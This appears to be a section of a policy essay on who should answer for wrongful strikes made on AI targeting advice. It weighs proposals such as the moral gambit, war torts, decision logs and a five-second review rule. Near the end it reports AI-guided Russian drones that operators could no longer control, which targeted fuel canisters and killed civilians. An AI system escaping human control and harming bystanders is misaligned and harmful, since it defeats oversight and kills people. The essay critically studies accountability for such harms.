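
Training operators may work better than changing the screen. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people should treat opaque military AI as a handler treats a combat dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but she knows what it does when it is confused and when to keep it on the leash. Wood wants future operators to be present while engineers train a system, try to trick it, and help repair and retrain it after mistakes. They would learn its habits, and it would be their job to refuse to use it when those habits make it dangerous.

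Wood did not test this argument, and points out where the comparison between machines and dogs fails. Unlike a dog's mistake, an error in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Machines fail because of bad data or enemy interference rather than fear. Handlers may also become too attached to machines. Wood tells of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

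Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone to understand what a system can do. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the theory deliberately leaves open whether this means knowing how the system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic.

Knowing how a system tends to behave can be enough to decide when to trust it. An officer who had seen the software mistake drilling rigs for launchers during training would double-check a truck with a long frame, even without understanding how the software made the mistake. But knowing the system's tendencies cannot explain a particular decision. If a dead man's family asked why the software had marked his truck, telling them that it is usually right about trucks would not answer their question.

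An officer may not be able to learn software's habits as well as a handler learns a dog's. The handler usually finds out soon whether the dog was right, while the officer may never learn what was in a building she approved for attack. A dog may hesitate when it is unsure, but software can present a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. An update can also suddenly change the software's behaviour. Wood concedes that familiarity does not always make owners better at predicting even a dog's behaviour, and that some technical knowledge is necessary.

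Wood argues that the approach also makes clear who is responsible, because a handler answers for what the animal does. Holding the software's handler responsible is fair if she has real power to refuse and has learned the relevant weakness, but not if the software makes an error it has never made before.

### Testing with better software

Of these trials, only the one by Everett and colleagues used a machine clearly better than the people. It tested the order in which the person and the AI answer and, less directly, criticism by the AI. Agudo and colleagues' AI was right two-thirds of the time, about as often as their participants in the easiest case to compare. The firefighting decisions had no agreed right answers, and the triage AI working alone followed the guidelines no more often than people working alone. Kahn and colleagues' West Point cadets also answered before seeing any advice,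 but no group saw the advice first. None of these trials tested planting errors to keep people alert or having a human reviewer argue against each strike.

An army could run a more useful trial without taking much of its officers' time. To test whether a design raises the share of errors that officers catch from 40% to 60%, it would need about 100 errors in each group. If the software is right 95% of the time, that means 2,000 recommendations per group, which 20 officers could review in less than two hours at one minute each. Using old cases with known answers, the army could count both the wrong recommendations each group caught and the right ones it rejected. It would have to repeat the trial after several months of normal use to find out whether officers were still checking the recommendations.

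## Proposed accountability structures and how they stand up to the evidence

Even if an army finds a team design that works, some errors will get through, and somebody will have to answer for the resulting deaths. Philosophers, lawyers, campaigners and governments have proposed ways to decide who. Three questions help in assessing each proposal: whom does it hold responsible, does that person have enough control and knowledge to deserve it, and what would it have changed in a strike that someone approved on bad machine advice?

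The case in which software mistook a drilling rig for a rocket launcher is a useful test of the proposed accountability structures. An officer approved the strike after a minute, and seven people died. It may not be possible to convict anyone under existing law.

### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a "moral gambit", which *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) quotes and criticises. Before an autonomous weapon is used, the people who design, build or deploy it would accept moral responsibility for whatever follows, even though they know it may do things they cannot predict. They would have to accept this responsibility as individuals, not just because of their rank.

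Taddeo and Blanchard add several safeguards to make the gambit fair. People must be able to understand how the weapon works, and those who decide to use it must have that understanding and weigh the risks and benefits beforehand. The armed forces must also have a process for finding and correcting mistakes, and must audit how they buy and use such weapons.

In the drilling rig case, the colonel who runs the targeting cell is the obvious person to take the gambit. He controls whether his staff use the software, and he may know its error rate, but he does not know that it will mistake this rig for a launcher. He would not learn this by accepting responsibility. He might learn it through the safeguards, since an audit could reveal that the training data included too few drilling rigs. The safeguards would therefore do more to protect the seven people than his acceptance would.

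Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They classify a weapon by its purpose, so one meant to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even if it sometimes kills people. That makes the limit hard to apply to a truck with a crew inside, because an army could say it only wanted to destroy the truck. It could say the same about nearly every vehicle it attacks.

Chomanski objects that armed forces would not enforce the bargain. He imagines an officer called Jay who takes the gambit and loses. Jay is now morally responsible for serious damage, but this means little inside an institution unless he also faces legal, professional or reputational consequences. Chomanski doubts that he would, and cites the 2021 Kabul drone strike, after which the Pentagon punished nobody. Part of the explanation is that, as Amnesty International found, American commanders decide whether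 a case goes to trial, even though a trial might cast doubt on their own conduct. Chomanski also expects little outside pressure, because voters and politicians know little about foreign policy and journalists rely on officials for information.

The accident record mostly supports this objection. The military disciplined 16 people over the attack on the Kunduz hospital, but nobody over the Patriot shootdowns. The objection also applies to any other proposal that relies on armed forces to punish their own members. Chomanski accepts that Jay might still blame himself and that outsiders might blame him too, so the gambit would still have some meaning.

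Strict enforcement could also discourage officers from using the software. Suppose an officer has to answer for every wrongful strike she approves on the software's advice, but not for honest mistakes of her own. In the earlier example, she would approve 150 wrongful strikes out of 1,000 on her own and 50 with the software. She would have to answer for all 50 if she used it, but only for the ten reckless ones if she didn't. An officer who wanted to protect her career would leave the software off, and 100 more strikes would hit the wrong people. An army could avoid this by judging mistakes made with and without the software by the same standard.

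### Deciding in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes that commanders decide in advance what an autonomous system may do. They would record this in an "advance control directive", based on the advance care directive in which a patient tells doctors which treatments to give if she later becomes unable to decide. The commander's directive would cover future situations that move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert.

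One proposal holds the commander who wrote the directive responsible. She has a better claim to control than an officer with one minute to decide, because she can take days to consult lawyers, study the system's test results and imagine what might go wrong.

The medical comparison has a weakness, since a patient's directive covers her own body and a commander's covers strangers who never agreed to it. A more practical problem is that something has to judge whether the situation matches the directive. A directive might permit attacks on launchers if no civilians are nearby. The strike on the drilling rig would have complied, because the software mistook the rig for a launcher and judged the house empty. Saving the seven people would have taken a more specific directive, such as one that required a second picture, from another angle, of any parked truck that threatened nobody. To write that,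 the commander would have had to know how the software tends to fail.

### Paying without proving fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in 2016 that states pay compensation for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. The proposal covered cases in which an autonomous weapon seriously violates the law of war but nobody has the state of mind that a war crime requires. Crootof's 2022 article *War Torts* extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

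Under the broader version, the families of the drilling crew would have to prove only that the state's missile killed their relatives, not that the state broke the law of war. What the officer believed and how carefully she looked would not matter, so the families could be helped without anyone pretending that she was guilty.

War torts would also avoid giving states an incentive to leave good software switched off. A state that pays the same for a death whether a person or a machine made the mistake has reason to use whichever makes fewer mistakes. It also has reason to prevent deaths that occur when the software is right. In the earlier example of 100 attacks, a scheme that covered only the software's errors would compensate the families of the ten people it misidentified, while Crootof's broader version would also cover the 1,500 bystanders.

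The main weakness is that states would have to agree to pay, and those that bomb most have the most to lose. A rich state might also treat the payments as one more cost of war. Someone independent would have to decide whose missile it was, since a government may deny firing it, as President Trump did over Minab. Families would also be compensated without learning who killed their relatives and why, which Sparrow thinks they deserve to know.

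### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, already requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase still had no clear definition in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is also unclear which weapons the policy should cover. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

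Some vagueness is sensible, because shooting down a missile calls for less deliberation than bombing a block of flats. But it is hard to prove that someone broke a rule that requires only what is appropriate. The officer who approved the strike on the drilling rig chose a specific target and looked at a picture of it, so her superiors could say that she had followed the rule. She and her commander would be formally responsible, but neither would have known more because of the rule.

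In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a more detailed version into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a repository of incidents, including near misses. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

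The repository is the part most likely to have saved the drilling crew. If the software had mistaken another rig for a launcher a month earlier, and the targeting cell had received a report of the error, the officer would have had a reason to ask for a second picture. She would have deserved more blame if she had ignored the report. But a report helps only if it reaches the people who need it, and the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab did not.

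The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office would also have more to test. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president told the armed forces in June to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon has since begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

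### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026 ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed a rule that would be much easier to enforce. Congress would require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system attacks people. Commanders could waive the requirement if necessary for a mission, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without any delay would be exempt.

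ARI bases the figure on studies of how quickly people understand a situation, one of which tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. People need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time helps less. But a driver can see the road, while much of what an officer knows about a distant truck comes from the software she is supposed to check. Five seconds may be enough for her to understand what the screen shows without being enough to find out whether it is wrong.

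The paper also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot take in a recommendation and override it, which suggests that its own five-second figure is too short. ARI calls the figure a deliberately conservative minimum and accepts that time does little good without training, a well-designed screen and superiors who expect people to question the machine.

The rule would not have changed the strike on the drilling rig, since the officer took a minute. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person took four times the proposed five-second minimum. Under the rule, a cell of 20 could approve 1,000 strikes in just over four minutes, and each officer could then say that she had taken the time the law required. ARI's main historical example is the Patriot missile, but a Patriot battery facing an incoming missile might well qualify for the exemption.

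The waiver is more valuable than the five seconds. A commander who wanted a weapon to attack without human approval would have to request and justify an exception. That would make her answerable for removing human approval, a decision she does control and has time to think about.

ARI also gives an example of how a required human step can fail. After Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human act. Eleven days later an officer ordered launchers to be made ready, intending to prepare them but not to fire, and the system immediately attacked the American F/A-18. The officer either did not know that the order would have this effect or had forgotten.

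ARI's second proposal addresses that kind of ignorance. Before the Pentagon signs a contract, the company would have to document what data it trained the system on, where it tested the system, how the system fails, and what the system should not be used for. Such a document could have helped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Maven's image recognition had been trained on data from the American war in Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until the military collected new satellite images.

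A document that listed drilling rigs as a known problem could have led planners to require a second look. It would also make blame fairer, because a company that hid the problem, or a commander who ignored it, would have known about it. It could not list failures that nobody had discovered.

### What a decision log can prove

A log that stores only approvals cannot show whether an officer looked carefully. If it also stored which pictures the officer opened and for how long, investigators could more easily tell a mistake made after careful review from a careless approval. However, officers might learn to leave pictures open to appear careful.

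Filler thinks that AI could make military decisions easier to reconstruct, because decisions people make under stress have always been hard to explain afterwards, but warns that "Traceability is not Accountability". Traceability means only that someone can work out how a system reached its output. A perfect log of the drilling rig strike might show that the software was 95% confident and that the officer looked at the picture for 50 seconds. It could not establish whether 50 seconds was long enough, or ensure that anyone answered for the deaths.

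Logs can make it easier to avoid responsibility. Filler describes a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation steps let leaders feel that a procedure authorised the killing and that they did not choose it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a similar "moral buffer" and discusses oversight throughout a system's life as one remedy. A fully completed log could serve as such a buffer.

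Filler wants records to name the people who accepted a risk, chose a design or took a shortcut, as well as the person who approved the strike. Developers would answer for flaws they could have foreseen, operators for their judgment in the situation, commanders for authorising the system, and states for the rules that govern it. This fits what each party controls much better than blaming the officer for everything. The problem of many hands remains, since each party might have a good excuse.

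A log would work better at Minab, where commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old, because it should show who they were. But the Pentagon can keep the log secret, as it has its inquiry. The log would be harder to suppress if an outside body held a copy, though armed forces will object that it contains secrets an enemy would want.

### British plans and the dead nobody counts

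Britain is building the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to fuse data from many sensors and help people decide which targets to attack. The government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* tells companies to "Assume automation; prove trust" and to design for operations at machine speed, with audit trails that nobody can alter. According to Human Rights Watch, the British army has tried a prototype called ASGARD in Estonia and said it could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes.

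The Ministry of Defence says people would still make the decisions. POST, which provides research for the UK Parliament, relays the ministry's example of drones that slip past a navy ship on their way to a British base. The system passes the ship's data to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. This is a relatively easy case, because drones flying towards a military base are unlikely to be civilian. It gives little indication of how a decider would check a harder case, such as a parked truck in a village.

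British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars' *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness", and the phrase is open to the same objection as the American wording. Computer Weekly reports that when a House of Lords committee urged the government to proceed with caution, the government replied that caution was already part of its approach.

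Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, points out that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, an army may not know whether its software is right 95% of the time or 80%, and so whether an officer's review improves the results or makes them worse. The government can also hardly show that its machine is the better analyst.

Counting civilian harm can also show that a system has not helped. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation conducted outside the military for Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the US introduced the technology, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is evidence against the assumption that more AI means fewer civilian deaths, but it does not establish that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

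Recording harm can give commanders the knowledge that responsibility requires, although it does not by itself hold anyone responsible. For example, a commander whose records show repeated attacks on drilling rigs cannot say that nobody could have known.

### What a supplier can forbid

Companies can also limit what armed forces do with their software. In 2026, according to ARI, Anthropic wanted to keep certain safety guardrails in its contract with the Pentagon, which wanted full use of the technology. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March. The military was using Claude in the war on Iran during the same weeks, so the dispute did not keep the model out of targeting work.

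A supplier often knows more than its customer about how a model fails, which gives it some responsibility for the uses it permits. But it has much less control over a particular strike and may not learn that the strike took place. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the attacks on the drilling rig or the school in Minab, because people approved both.

Users may not know about the limits either. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* relays a Bloomberg report in which officials said that people who use tools such as Maven often develop their own understanding of what is allowed, which can differ from the contract. According to the same report, Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that should disqualify it. This check is more likely to stop a bad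 strike than a contract clause the officer has never read, if commanders do not bypass the warning.

Some people will object that a company has no business overruling an elected government's decisions about how to fight. That objection is stronger against a company that wants to veto individual strikes than against one that refuses to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. In either case, a government can usually look for a less scrupulous supplier, so company policies are a poor substitute for law.

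### Rules between states

Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they agree on safeguards. These would include human control at a speed and scale people can mentally handle, systems whose outputs people can explain and trace, and an accessible way for victims to get redress. It also argues that an army is not allowed to create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse skipping precautions. This would move responsibility from the officer to the planners who set the pace.

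The harm a moratorium would do depends on whether the software is the better analyst. If it is, giving it up would mean more wrongful strikes. If it is no more accurate than Maven was in the Pentagon's 2024 figures, stopping would slow the army down but probably save lives. An army that wanted an exception could reasonably be required to prove first that its software is the better analyst, which would be another reason to record civilian harm.

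Formal negotiations have concentrated on autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Russian drones that used AI to find their own way attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) writes that their operators could no longer control them and that the drones had learned to target fuel canisters. One exploded near three civilians running for shelter and killed them. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime. A person must have chosen fuel canisters as the target, so someone had some control even though the drone's path was unpredictable.

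The UN and the ICRC warned in August that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" on machines that target people. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, which may or may not be legally binding.

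The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. More than 120 states, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC support a treaty. They want to ban some weapons outright and place the rest under human control. The conference normally works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty that most governments want. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, but it would not bind the states that stayed out.

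Governments disagree less about responsibility in the abstract. UN experts agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and Filler notes that China has told the same forum that humans must remain responsible for military AI. Versions of the experts' draft text from 2024 and 2025 also called for context-appropriate human judgement and control. Governments can easily accept such language because it does not specify who must answer for a wrongful strike, or to whom.

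Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the officer who approved the strike on the drilling rig, because a person made the final decision. The same is true of the reported strikes in Gaza and of Minab. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could also encourage armies to add a person who approves whatever the machine recommends, since that would take the system outside the rules. States discussed other military uses of AI in separate informal exchanges in June 2026, which produced no binding rules.

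The proposals differ most in what has to happen before anyone is answerable:

| Proposal | Who is responsible | Trigger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral gambit | People who knowingly accept the risk | Harm they could not predict | Excludes lethal weapons; armies may not enforce it |
| Advance control directive | The commander who writes it | Harm from actions it authorised | Software may misjudge whether its terms apply |
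| War torts | The state | Harm to civilians | States must agree to pay |
| US directive | Commanders and operators | Too little human judgment | No clear definition of "appropriate" |
| Five-second minimum | Whoever breaks or waives it | An autonomous attack without the delay | Too short to check the machine's answer |
| Decision logs | Whoever the records identify | An investigation | The army controls the records |
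| Suppliers' limits | The supplier and its customer | A breach of contract | The supplier cannot see most strikes |
| Moratorium on AI targeting | The state | Basing a target decision on AI | Costs lives if the software is more accurate |
| Geneva rules | Undecided | Undecided | May not bind anyone or cover decision support |
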